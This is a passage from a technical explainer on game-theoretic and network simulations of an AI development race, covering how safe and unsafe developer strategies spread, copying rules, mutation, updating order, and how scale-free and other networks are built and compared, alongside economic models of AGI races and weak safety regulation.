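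Nobody is likely to find an exact and efficient formula for strong selection either. For several models of competition on networks, computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can calculate a newcomer's chance of taking over on every network unless P = NP, which most of them believe is false. These proofs concern the worst case, so the calculation may still be easy on a particular network, and they don't rule out estimating the chance by simulation. If 250 independent runs each end with everyone safe or everyone unsafe, the standard error of the unsafe share is at most about three percentage points, although it may be larger here because the runs reuse the same ten networks of each type.

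### Checking a simulation against the algebra

A simulation of 1,000 developers can contain mistakes that nobody notices, because there is no known answer to check it against. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore began with a well-mixed population of 100, for which Han and colleagues had already derived the zone boundaries, and reproduced those boundaries before moving on to other networks.

The two methods could have disagreed, because they measure slightly different things. The algebra gives the share of time that a population spends in each state when developers occasionally experiment at random. Each simulation starts from a random mixture of strategies and includes no such experimentation, so if all developers come to play the same strategy, nothing changes after that.

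The two methods agree because Cimpeanu and colleagues assigned the starting strategies at random. If both strategies are equally likely, about half the developers start safe, so each strategy meets an even mix of opponents and the risk-dominant one earns more on average from the first step. In short races, this advantage persists or grows as the strategy spreads, so it usually takes over. The argument doesn't cover long races with very little risk, where a developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival and the population moves towards a mixture of the two strategies.

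The outcome of a simulation could depend on the initial share of safe developers. With p_r = 0.9 and the other values of the short race unchanged, the race is in the compliance zone, and safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only when they make up more than 14% of the population. A simulation that started with 10% safe developers would usually end with everyone unsafe. At p_r = 0.7, in the dilemma zone, the threshold is 79%. A simulation that started with 90% safe developers would probably stay safe, even though the unsafe strategy should spread according to the algebra.

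Chance variation in the starting shares matters much less. Among 100 developers, the number that start out safe typically differs from 50 by about five. This moves the boundary between the dilemma and compliance zones by about 0.014 in p_r, well below the 0.05 steps by which Cimpeanu and colleagues varied the risk.

This check can reveal errors in the payoffs or the copying rule, but it barely tests the code that builds the networks, since every developer in a well-mixed population has the same links. For scale-free networks, the nearest substitute is to have someone else write a separate program and compare the results.

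### What developers can foresee

Simulated developers only imitate others, so they cannot make threats, respond to them, or cut their own spending because they expect a rival to make up the difference. Economists usually assume instead that each firm works out how others will respond and chooses accordingly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and a disaster would end the profits of both. The threat of both racing later can give them a reason to hold back now.

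Equations can also support general proofs, which cover every value that satisfies their assumptions and let the reader see which assumptions the result needs. By contrast, Cimpeanu and colleagues tested short races at 357 combinations of the speed s (17 values) and the risk p_r (21 values), always with the same prize, market and cost of safety, and their charts show results only for those combinations. However, general proofs usually require a much simpler model of the industry, with a few firms and no network.

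### The number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

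If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that firms don't withdraw because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win.

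Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, some of the extra resources can go into safety. A simulation could have produced the same pattern at particular parameter values, but it would have been hard to tell that a single cutoff governed both results.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each competitor races harder when there are more of them. In this model, a disaster at any laboratory destroys the future earnings of all of them. Going faster improves a laboratory's own chance of winning the prize but endangers every laboratory, and the laboratory counts only its own share of that danger. Gan proves that with more laboratories, each would require a larger reduction in danger before accepting a month's delay.

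The two models differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down when a firm convincingly commits to safety, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly in the main example, and that their response depends on how the prize is divided. The general result about the number of laboratories is more secure than Gan's figures, which rest on assumed values. For example, Gan's headline comparison is between a final stretch of development that lasts 18 months in a race and one that lasts 69 months under a common rule, and the 18 months comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

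### Weak safety rules

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain instead of a race. A general-purpose developer builds an AI system to a safety level β₀, where β no longer means selection intensity. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer system, and the two firms share the revenue, r·β₁. The developer's cost is c₀·β₀² and the specialist's is c₁·(β₁ − β₀)².

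The model can be solved backwards, starting with the specialist's choice. Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and that the firms split the revenue equally. The specialist does best by adding 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The developer knows this and also contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety. The specialist will still find it barely worthwhile to do all the work. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's drops to 0.005. A weaker minimum of 0.38 reduces safety more, because the developer still prefers to contribute nothing and the product ends up about a quarter less safe than it would be without a rule. Below 0.375, the developer goes back to contributing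 0.25 and the rule has no effect.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these types of cost and revenue, some minimum safety requirement just below the unregulated level will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. An imitation model in which the developer does not anticipate the specialist's response would leave out this mechanism.

Regulating both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would have liked to agree on these levels beforehand, but without a rule the specialist would profit from breaking its promise once the developer had paid for its part. Regulation makes the promise credible. The proof shows that suitable small increases in both minimums always benefit both firms, but it assumes that customers reward safety and that neither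 firm has a competitor.

Even this model soon becomes impractical to solve by hand. Finding the exact minimum at which the developer changes its behaviour can require solving a fourth-degree equation, and when Laufer and colleagues add performance as a second quality, they use a computer to explore the results.

### Restraint between rival states

*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), a report by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon for the American research organisation RAND, examines when two states could agree to hold back. In their model, each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, beyond what domestic policy already requires. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, each chooses to comply with the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

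Sytsma and Moon conclude that restraint depends on verification, which depends on governments supervising their own companies. A government that doesn't know what its companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Fear of a catastrophe prevents some cheating, because the cheater would suffer too, but a state that cheats to win the race will be deterred only if it expects to be caught. Even when both states would prefer restraint, it can fail if one doubts that the other will open its industry to inspection.

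Verification becomes less useful as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheating. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating, but the other state always detects it and the cheater then loses 1 in every period until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, the cheater can expect nine periods of punishment, which outweigh the gain. If the chance is 30%, it can expect only 2.3, so cheating is worthwhile even though it is always detected. Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend developing penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives, and doing so early, while the threat of punishment can still support them.

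## How a simulation run works

A program cannot list every state of a network of 1,000 developers, but it can follow one possible history from a random start until the population settles down. Repeating this many times shows which outcomes are common. The program that Cimpeanu and colleagues describe works like this:

1. Give each developer one of two strategies at random, always safe (AS) or always unsafe (AU).
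2. Let each developer race against each of its neighbours.
3. Add up each developer's payoffs from these races. The total is f.
4. Pick a developer A at random, and then one of A's neighbours, B, at random.
5. Let A copy B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B))).
6. Go back to step 2. Each pass is one time step, and a generation has as many time steps as there are developers, so a developer gets one chance per generation to copy somebody, on average.
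7. After a fixed number of generations, take the average share of unsafe developers over the last 1,000 steps.

Developers can change strategy only between races, so the program can look up the result of step 2 in the payoff table without playing the rounds. Each time step therefore covers a whole race, whether it lasts 100 rounds or a million.

The table contains average payoffs, so no simulated developer has an accident. In the short race worked out earlier, with p_r raised to 0.7, an unsafe developer earns 45.4 against a safe rival, while two safe developers earn 51 each. A safe developer with one safe rival would almost never copy a neighbour that earned 45.4. If the program drew accidents at random, the neighbour would earn 151 three times out of ten and nothing the rest of the time, and the safe developer would copy it whenever it avoided an accident. Real firms see their rivals' actual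 results, which depend partly on luck, and the simulations leave this out.

### The copying rule in numbers

The formula in step 5 is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula of the same shape in physics. There, β is the inverse of temperature, so a low β means a lot of random noise. With β = 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

| B's payoff minus A's | Probability that A copies B |
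|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 50 | 1, to 21 decimal places |

A developer that earns 1 less than its neighbour copies it about three times out of four. A developer that earns 1 more still copies its neighbour about one time in four, which is a mistake if the aim is to earn more. Such mistakes practically never happen when the gap is 50.

Suppose A is safe and has three neighbours, of which only B is unsafe. B's only other neighbour is safe. In the short race with p_r = 0.5, A earns 51 + 51 + 1.8 = 103.8 and B earns 2 × 75.6 = 151.2. The gap is 47.4, so A is practically certain to copy B. If the race takes a million rounds and nothing else changes, A earns 3.8 and B earns 1.2, but A still copies B about 7% of the time.

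Developers with the same β therefore imitate almost without error in short races but rather carelessly in long ones. The formula uses only the product of β and the payoff gap. In *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, a survey of how networks and copying rules affect simple games, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) note that rescaling the payoffs under this rule is equivalent to changing the intensity of selection. Cutting the prize in the short race from 10,000 to 1,000 would have almost the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 0.1, so a value of β means little without the size of the payoffs.

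The number of neighbours matters in the same way, because developers compare total payoffs (the study also tried dividing these by the number of links). On a square lattice with p_r = 0.5, a safe developer's total in the long race is 2.9 higher than an unsafe one's when each has two safe and two unsafe neighbours. In a well-mixed population of 100, where everyone has 99 rivals, the difference is about 72 if the program also adds up payoffs there. Moving from the well-mixed population to the lattice therefore changes who competes with whom and makes developers much more likely to copy a less successful neighbour. This extra noise would not move the zone boundaries in a well-mixed population, where they are the same for every β above zero, but it may move them on a network.

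Roca and his co-authors tested how β changes the effect of networks by running two-player games with the Fermi rule on lattices and scale-free networks. The network's effect weakened each time they lowered β, from 10 to 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Most payoffs in their games are around 1, like those in the long race, while payoffs in the short race are in the tens. At β = 1, selection in the short race is therefore stronger than at their highest setting, and selection in the long race is closer to the settings at which the network lost influence. If a network changes behaviour more in short races than in long ones, some of the difference may come from the greater noise in long races.

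Cimpeanu and colleagues list only one value, β = 1, and justify it by citing earlier simulations and laboratory experiments. In a later version of the race with different payoffs, Fernández Domingos and Han found that β = 0.01 best fitted people's choices.

### Run length and averages

Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the scale-free networks for 10,000 generations and the other populations for 1,000. With 1,000 developers, a run of 10,000 generations gives developers up to ten million chances to copy another's strategy. For each data point, they made 25 runs on each of ten networks of the same type, which gives 250 runs and up to 2.5 billion chances. The chart of short races has 357 points, so filling it in for one type of scale-free network takes up to about 890 billion chances. The real number may be lower because a program can stop as soon as all developers have the same strategy.

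An average over 250 runs can hide how individual runs ended. If the chart shows 40% unsafe developers, every run may have settled at about 40%, or all developers may have ended up unsafe in 100 runs and safe in the other 150. The difference matters to a regulator. In the first case, some firms will always cut corners, and inspectors have to find them. In the second, the whole industry becomes either safe or unsafe, and a small early intervention might decide which. The standard deviation between runs would distinguish the two cases, since it would be close to zero in the first and 49 percentage points in the second.

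In a well-mixed short race, a run is more likely to end with all developers using the same strategy, because a strategy that gets ahead usually takes over. Runs on scale-free networks may end with either one strategy or a mix. The supplement to the preprint by Cimpeanu and colleagues shows typical runs of the short race. At some levels of risk, the hubs remain safer than the other developers after the population has settled, so those runs must have kept a mix of strategies.

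Because every point on the chart uses the same ten networks, two points cannot differ merely because one of them happened to get unusual networks. But Cimpeanu and colleagues also write of "pre-seeding" the networks with agents, which may mean that they fixed the starting strategies too. If they did, the largest hub on each network had the same starting strategy in every run. With only ten networks, there is about a one-in-nine chance that at least eight of these hubs shared a starting strategy. That imbalance would push every point on the chart in the same direction, and more runs on the same networks would not correct it.

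### What happens without mutation

The 2022 simulations have no mutation (the occasional random experiments that Han and colleagues included in their algebra), so a strategy that disappears cannot come back.

Without mutation, no developer tries cutting corners once the whole population is safe, and the run counts as a lasting success for safety. The simulations therefore don't test whether a safe industry would stay safe. In the short race with p_r = 0.5, a single developer that started cutting corners in a safe, well-mixed population would earn 75.6 from each rival. The others would earn 51 from nearly all of theirs, and they would soon copy it.

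A scale-free network might resist unsafe behaviour better, depending on which developer tries it. A developer with two safe neighbours earns 151.2 if it turns unsafe. A safe neighbour with three links earns 103.8 and will copy it. A safe neighbour with four links earns 154.8 and usually won't, and the unsafe developer is likely to return to safety if it compares itself with that neighbour. A hub with 60 links earns 4,536 when it turns unsafe, far more than a neighbour with few links can earn. A safe network could therefore survive many attempts by developers with few links and still be overturned by one attempt at a hub. Simulations with mutation would show how often this happens.

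Without mutation, a mixed population on any connected network will eventually lose one of its strategies through a long enough series of copying mistakes, but this can take longer than any computer could run. In the long race with p_r = 0.1 and p_fo = 0.5, the two strategies earn the same when about 83% of a well-mixed population is safe. Unsafe developers earn more when the safe share is above that level, and safe developers earn more when it is below, so the population keeps returning to the mixture. Roca and his co-authors studied a game with the same structure and concluded that the mixture matters more than the uniform state that eventually replaces it, because the population stays mixed for an extremely long time.

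The absence of mutation also affects simulations of regulation. Cimpeanu and colleagues represent a regulated developer as one that plays SAFE whatever it earns, which they call a safety zealot. A single zealot keeps the population from ever becoming entirely unsafe. Universal safety is then the only state the population cannot leave, and every run would end there if it lasted long enough. This hardly matters in short races, because developers too rarely copy a less successful neighbour. In long races they often do, and 10,000 generations give them many opportunities. Some of a zealot's influence in a long race could therefore arise because a fully safe population cannot return to unsafe conduct without mutation. Zealots had very little effect in well-mixed populations, but according to the supplement they might have a significant one if β were much lower and developers also experimented.

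Later race models do include mutation. Fernández Domingos and Han, for instance, set its rate at 0.02 in their reference case.

### The order of updating

The algorithm above uses asynchronous updating, in which at most one developer changes its strategy in each time step. In synchronous updating, all developers compare themselves with a neighbour at the same time, and any changes of strategy happen together. Suppose a safe and an unsafe developer compete only with each other. Under asynchronous updating, once one copies the other, they have the same strategy from then on. Under synchronous updating, both can copy at once, swapping strategies and remaining different.

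This detail was central to a well-known dispute. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players of a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice. In each generation all players updated simultaneously, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in striking patterns. For some payoffs, the share of cooperators approached the same value from any starting position. Other researchers took this as evidence that living in a fixed territory helps cooperation.

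A year later, Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated the experiment on a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators with a single defector in the middle. With synchronous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. They then changed only the updating, letting at most one player update at a time, and within about a hundred generations all the players were defecting. The same thing happened whenever the starting population included at least one defector.

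Huberman and Glance argued that real societies have no global clock, so a simulation that updates all agents at once can produce results that don't occur in the real world. They also considered whether synchronous updating could be defended as a way to represent slow information. When they let players update one at a time using old scores, longer delays led to more cooperation. Firms often learn about a rival's results months late, so it may be worth modelling the delay explicitly in a race model.

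The survey by Roca and his co-authors suggests that Huberman and Glance found an unusual case. When players copied a random neighbour with a probability proportional to its payoff lead, synchronous and asynchronous updating gave almost identical results across the full range of games tested. When players copied the best neighbour, as in Nowak and May's model, the results differed substantially in only one region of that range, which includes the game Huberman and Glance used.

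The choice of copying rule mattered much more. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli reported that a lattice often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift and each would rather let the other shovel. This seemed to contradict Nowak and May, since cooperators normally do better in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Roca and his colleagues traced the contradiction to the copying rules, because Hauert and Doebeli had used the proportional rule while Nowak and May had let players copy the best neighbour. When both games used the same rule, the lattice had similar effects in each. It helped cooperation when the temptation to defect was low and harmed it when the temptation was high. The change came at a temptation of about 1.15 under the proportional rule and about 1.7 under copy-the-best, on a scale where two cooperators earn 1 each.

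Cimpeanu and colleagues report in one sentence that synchronous updating gave similar results in their race, so their results are less likely to be an artefact of the kind that Huberman and Glance found. Asynchronous updating also suits an industry better. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, an earlier study of games on lattices, uses it for populations whose generations overlap. Similarly, firms don't all revise their safety policies on the same day, although a common legal deadline might make them do so.

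They don't report testing any other copying rule, and a different rule could change the result completely. When Roca and his co-authors had players choose the best reply to their neighbours' current strategies, almost all the effects of the network disappeared. For part of the race's dilemma zone, the same conclusion follows without a simulation. At p_r = 0.5 the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so a developer that worked out its best reply would cut corners whatever its neighbours did and however many it had, and every network would end up entirely unsafe. At that level of risk, a network can protect safety only if developers judge a strategy by how well their neighbours are doing with it.

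### Repeating the study

When the study appeared in 2022, its code was available only on request. The algorithm is short enough to program from the description, but the description leaves several choices open. For example, in one place a randomly chosen developer considers copying at the end of each generation, while in another a generation consists of as many time steps as there are developers, with at most one imitation per step. On a network of 1,000 developers, the first version would give each developer about ten chances to copy in a run, and the second about 10,000. The program probably used the second version, since ten chances each would leave little time for the population to settle.

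The final 1,000 "steps" are also ambiguous. If they are time steps, the average on a scale-free network covers only the last of the 10,000 generations. If they are generations, the average for lattices and well-mixed populations covers the entire run, including the random start. The difference doesn't affect a run that has already become uniform, but it might affect a mixed one. Roca and his co-authors avoid the problem by defining a time step as an average of one update per individual and averaging over the last 1,000 of 10,000 such steps.

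Ecologists devised the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard outline for describing agent-based models in words, to prevent this kind of uncertainty. It covers, among other things, how the model starts, what each agent does and in what order. An ODD description of the race would have included how many developers may copy in each generation and whether each network always starts with the same strategies.

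EGTtools, an open Python library from 2023, provides routines for the standard calculations in evolutionary games. Using these routines instead of writing new ones reduces the risk of coding errors, but researchers still have to choose β and the mutation rate and justify those choices.

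## How the networks are generated and compared

In the model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, each run starts with a list of links between developers. All links count equally, work in both directions and stay in place throughout. A link stands for both competition and imitation, so a developer can copy only its rivals. A real firm might copy one it doesn't compete with, as when a hospital adopts a checklist from an airline.

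In the earlier example of a star with four developers, the three outer developers can compare themselves only with the hub, so the hub is the model in three out of four comparisons. Each outer developer is the model in only one out of twelve.

### Complete graph and square lattice

The complete graph hardly needs an algorithm, since the program links every developer to every other, which takes 4,950 links for 100 developers.

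For the square lattice, the program places 1,024 developers on a 32 by 32 grid and links each one to the developers above, below, left and right of it. Developers on the border would have fewer rivals than the rest, so the program wraps the grid, joining the right edge to the left and the top to the bottom. Every developer then has exactly four rivals, and all positions are equivalent. A second version also links diagonal neighbours, giving each developer eight rivals.

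### Growing a scale-free network

The other two networks grow from a small core, one developer at a time. The better-known algorithm comes from *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), in which Barabási and Albert tried to explain why the web and other large networks contain nodes with enormous numbers of links. Each new node in their model forms m links, and each link goes to an existing node i with probability k_i/Σk, where k_i is the node's degree and Σk is the sum of all degrees. Barabási and Albert call this preferential attachment. They also tested growth and preferential attachment separately. Very large hubs practically disappear if new nodes link without regard to degree, and all nodes eventually become linked to each other if the preference remains but no new nodes arrive. Cimpeanu and colleagues use this Barabási–Albert (BA) model with m = 2.

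*Generic scale of the "scale-free" growing networks* proposes an even simpler rule, known as the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin (DMS) model. Each new node connects to both ends of a randomly chosen existing link.

A network of six developers is enough to compare the two rules. Developers 1, 2 and 3 start out all linked to one another. Developer 4 then links to two of them, say 1 and 2. The network now has five links, with developers 1 and 2 having three each and developers 3 and 4 having two each.

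When developer 5 arrives under the BA rule, its first link goes to developer 1 with probability 3/10 and to developer 3 with probability 2/10. Under the DMS rule, it picks one of the five links at random. Developer 1 has three of them and developer 3 has two, so their chances of gaining a rival are 3/5 and 2/5. The ratio is 3 to 2 under both rules, although the DMS rule doesn't use degrees. In general, a developer with k of the network's L links is at the end of a random link with probability k/L, so a developer with twice as many links is twice as likely to gain another.

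Suppose that developer 5 joins 1 and 3 under both rules. The networks can diverge when developer 6 arrives. Under the DMS rule, its two partners are always linked to each other already, so it always completes a triangle. Under the BA rule it chooses its partners separately, and they might be 3 and 4, which have no link. The results could look like this:

| Developer | Rivals under BA | Rivals under DMS |
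|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |

With so few developers, most pairs are linked, and a BA newcomer links to two developers who aren't linked to each other only about one time in five. Among 1,000 developers, nearly all pairs are unlinked, so BA newcomers rarely complete a triangle.

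Vazquez (2026), in *Local network growth*, argues that real networks get their hubs from local rules of this kind. A newcomer that starts at a random node and moves to one of its neighbours is more likely to reach a well-connected node, and the same step creates clustering. This doesn't require knowing the degree of every node in the network. A start-up that enters a market where two firms already compete follows something like the DMS rule, even if it knows nothing about the rest of the industry.

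### Measuring the networks

Every newcomer brings two links and every link has two ends, so both growing networks have an average degree of about 4.

The degree distribution P(k) is the share of developers with k links. In both models it becomes proportional to k⁻³ at high degrees, which means that developers with 40 links are about an eighth as common as those with 20. Dorogovtsev and colleagues derive the exact distribution for a very large DMS network,

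P(k) = 12 / [k(k + 1)(k + 2)],

and the BA model with m = 2 has the same limit. Half of the developers have two links, a fifth have three and a tenth have four. Only 1.4% have 20 or more, but these hold 14% of all link ends.

A network of 1,000 developers follows the power law only over a short range of degrees. Dorogovtsev and colleagues show that the law holds only for degrees well below the square root of the network's size, which is about 32 here. They estimate that a power law with this exponent can be observed only in networks of more than 100,000 nodes. The term "scale-free" therefore describes the algorithm that generates the simulated networks better than it describes their measurable degree distributions.

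The exact distribution implies that the largest hub in a DMS network of 1,000 nodes usually has about 80 links. Barabási and Albert estimate that a node which joined at time t_i has m·√(t/t_i) links at time t, which gives 63 for the oldest node when m = 2. The exact average for each of the three founding nodes is 56. The largest hub usually exceeds this average because it is the early node that happened to gain the most links, and links gained early attract more links later.

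Dorogovtsev and colleagues found that the starting core also has a lasting effect on the largest degrees. Cimpeanu and colleagues don't specify the core they used, so anyone rebuilding their networks may get slightly different hubs.

In the race study, a hub is a developer with at least a third as many links as the most connected developer. If the most connected developer has 80 links, the cut-off is 27 and about nine developers in 1,000 qualify. Developers with fewer than four links, about 70% of the total, form the low-degree class, and the rest are medium. Because the cut-off depends on a single developer, the number of hubs can vary a good deal between networks. There should be about 16 hubs if the most connected developer has 60 links, and four or five if it has 120.

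*Parameterizing Network Graph Heterogeneity using a Modified Weibull Distribution* (2022) lists several measures that can be used to quantify inequality between developers, of which the simplest is the variance of the degrees. It is zero when all developers have the same number of rivals, and averages about 29 for a DMS network of 1,000 developers. At that level of inequality, the typical developer has far fewer rivals than its rivals do. Developers have 4 rivals on average, but the developer at the end of a randomly chosen link has an average of 11.

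The last measure is clustering, the fraction of pairs of a developer's rivals that also compete with each other, averaged over all developers. It is 1 in a complete graph. On the lattice with four neighbours it is 0, because no two neighbours of a developer are adjacent. On the lattice with eight neighbours it is 0.43, because 12 of the 28 pairs of neighbours are adjacent.

Clustering in a DMS network can also be calculated by counting links. A developer starts with two rivals that compete with each other, and each later rival also links to one of the developer's existing rivals. So a developer with k rivals has k − 1 links among them, out of k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, and its clustering is 2/k. The average over the degree distribution is 0.74, which matches the value in *A statistical approach to the traceroute-like exploration of networks*. The six-developer example already reaches 0.73.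 The BA example has 0.47, but clustering in BA networks falls quickly as they grow. The formula in *Mean-field theory for clustering coefficients in Barabási-Albert networks*, (m − 1)/8 · (ln N)²/N, gives 0.006 for N = 1,000, though this is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

| Network | Developers | Average degree | Largest degree | Degree variance | Clustering | Generations per run |
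|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 100 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Lattice, 4 neighbours | 1,024 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Lattice, 8 neighbours | 1,024 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.43 | 1,000 |
| BA | 1,000 | 4 | about 80 | about 29 | near 0 | 10,000 |
| DMS | 1,000 | 4 | about 80 | about 29 | 0.74 | 10,000 |

### What each comparison isolates

Cimpeanu and colleagues set the average degree of the scale-free networks to 4 to match the lattice. This was sensible because each developer's payoff is the total from all its races. If everyone is safe in the short race worked out earlier, developers earn an average of 204 on the lattice and both scale-free networks, but 5,049 on the complete graph.

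The lattice has ten times as many developers as the complete graph, each developer has 4 rivals instead of 99, and clustering drops from 1 to 0. If the results had been very different, it would have been impossible to tell which change was responsible. They were nearly the same. The simplest explanation is that none of these properties matters much when all developers have equal degrees, though two effects could also have cancelled each other out. A complete graph of 1,000 developers would at least have removed the difference in size. The lattice with eight neighbours is a useful second check, but it both doubles the number of rivals and adds triangles, so it cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

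The argument about inequality between developers relies mostly on comparing the lattice with the BA network. The two networks have the same size and average degree, and clustering is close to zero in both. But two random developers are 16 steps apart on average on the wrapped lattice, and only about four in a BA network of this size. A strategy can therefore spread through the BA network after being copied far fewer times, so some of the difference in safety could come from these shorter paths rather than from the hubs.

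The runs also differ in length. Cimpeanu and colleagues explain that the networks settle at different rates and that they chose population sizes and run lengths to save computing time. However, in the supplement to their preprint, they mention late convergence on some of the lattices, which ran for a tenth as many generations as the scale-free networks. If a lattice run stopped before the population had settled, the chart shows a temporary mixture next to a final outcome. Running the lattices for 10,000 generations would show whether this happened.

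The cleanest comparison is between BA and DMS networks, which have the same size, average degree, degree distribution and run length but differ greatly in clustering. Research on simpler games suggests caution even here. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, found that clustering helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) found that cooperation does badly on another highly clustered scale-free network. It attributes this to the distance between hubs, which mostly linked to nodes of low degree, and not to the clustering.

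DMS networks don't seem to have this problem. Dorogovtsev and colleagues calculate that the developers who arrived s-th and s′-th are linked with a probability of about 1/√(s·s′). This is 5% for the 10th and 40th arrivals, and 0.17% for the 400th and 900th. The growth formula of Barabási and Albert gives the same expression for BA networks with m = 2, so old hubs should compete with one another about equally often in both types of network.

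The DMS and BA networks still differ in path length. A DMS newcomer joins two developers that are already neighbours, so it never shortens the path between existing developers, whereas a BA newcomer can connect two distant parts of the network. Any effect of the DMS network might therefore come from its triangles or from its longer paths.

Assenza and colleagues used a single algorithm with adjustable clustering, devised by Petter Holme and Beom Jun Kim, instead of comparing two separate algorithms. A new developer's first link follows preferential attachment. With probability p, its next link goes to a neighbour of the developer it just joined; otherwise it follows preferential attachment again. Clustering rises with p while the degree distribution stays proportional to k⁻³. A steady rise in safety with p would be better evidence that clustering increases safety than a difference between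 two networks, although paths may also lengthen as clustering rises.

In one comparison, Cimpeanu and colleagues keep the network unchanged and instead divide each developer's total payoff by its number of links. Hubs still have many rivals and imitators, but they no longer gain from summing more payoffs. This isolates the effect of accumulated payoffs fairly well, but it also shrinks the differences between developers' payoffs, which makes copying more error-prone in long races.

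The size of a scale-free network is worth varying because an effect of hubs among 1,000 developers might be much weaker among 20. The largest degree grows with the square root of the population, so with 100 developers, the number used in the complete graph, the largest hub would have only about 25 links. In the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, larger networks with the same average degree support more cooperation because their degrees vary more.

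### Better controls

A random graph would help to separate the effect of hubs from the effect of short paths. *Journey Through the World of Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2025) credits Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi with the version that fixes the number of links and Edgar Gilbert with the one that links each pair of nodes with the same probability. For 1,000 developers and an average degree of 4, that probability is 0.4%. Paths in such a graph are short, but the best-connected developer has only 11 or 12 rivals. If safety in the random graph resembled safety on the lattice, short paths could not explain the result for the BA network. About 18 developers would have no rivals, and the researcher would have to leave them out or link them by hand.

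Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 small-world model allows a more direct test of the effect of short paths. It starts with developers in a ring, each linked to the two nearest on either side, which gives an average degree of 4 and a clustering coefficient of 0.5. The program then goes through the links and, with a small probability, moves one end of each to a random developer. A few of these shortcuts greatly reduce the distance between developers but leave most triangles intact and create no hubs.

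A researcher can also vary inequality gradually. In *From Scale-free to Erdos-Rényi Networks*, Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno created a family of networks controlled by a single parameter, α. Each new link goes to a random node with probability α and otherwise follows preferential attachment, so α = 0 produces a BA network and α = 1 a random graph. *Synchronizability determined by coupling strengths and topology on Complex Networks* uses these networks to study how linked oscillators synchronize. It describes them as comparable in clustering, average distance and correlations, so that only the degree distribution differs. In the prisoner's dilemma, *Robustness of Cooperation* found that outcomes change smoothly from one end of such a range to the other. For the race, simulating the intermediate networks as well as the two extremes would show how unequal an industry has to be before its network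 affects safety.

Degree-preserving rewiring tests whether it matters who competes with whom when each developer's number of rivals is fixed. The program picks two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, unless that would duplicate a link or join a developer to itself. After many swaps, each developer has as many rivals as before, but the rivals are otherwise random.

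Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, applied this method to BA networks of 4,000 players with an average degree of 4. The rewired networks had less cooperation than the originals but more than random graphs. Part of the benefit of a BA network therefore comes from its unequal degrees, and the rest comes from its pattern of links. On the original networks, players who never stopped cooperating formed one connected group around the hubs. Rewiring removed many of the links between hubs and sometimes split this group into several pieces, which defectors could invade more easily. The players in this study never copied a less successful neighbour and all updated at once, so the size of each part might be different in the race.

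Rewiring would also test the race study's code. BA and DMS networks have nearly the same degree distribution, so after enough swaps they are practically the same kind of network and the simulation should give the same results on both.

The most economical test of hubs and triangles together would use four growing networks:

| | Few triangles | Many triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Large hubs | BA | DMS |
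| No large hubs | Newcomer joins two random developers | Newcomer joins both ends of a link that no earlier newcomer has chosen |

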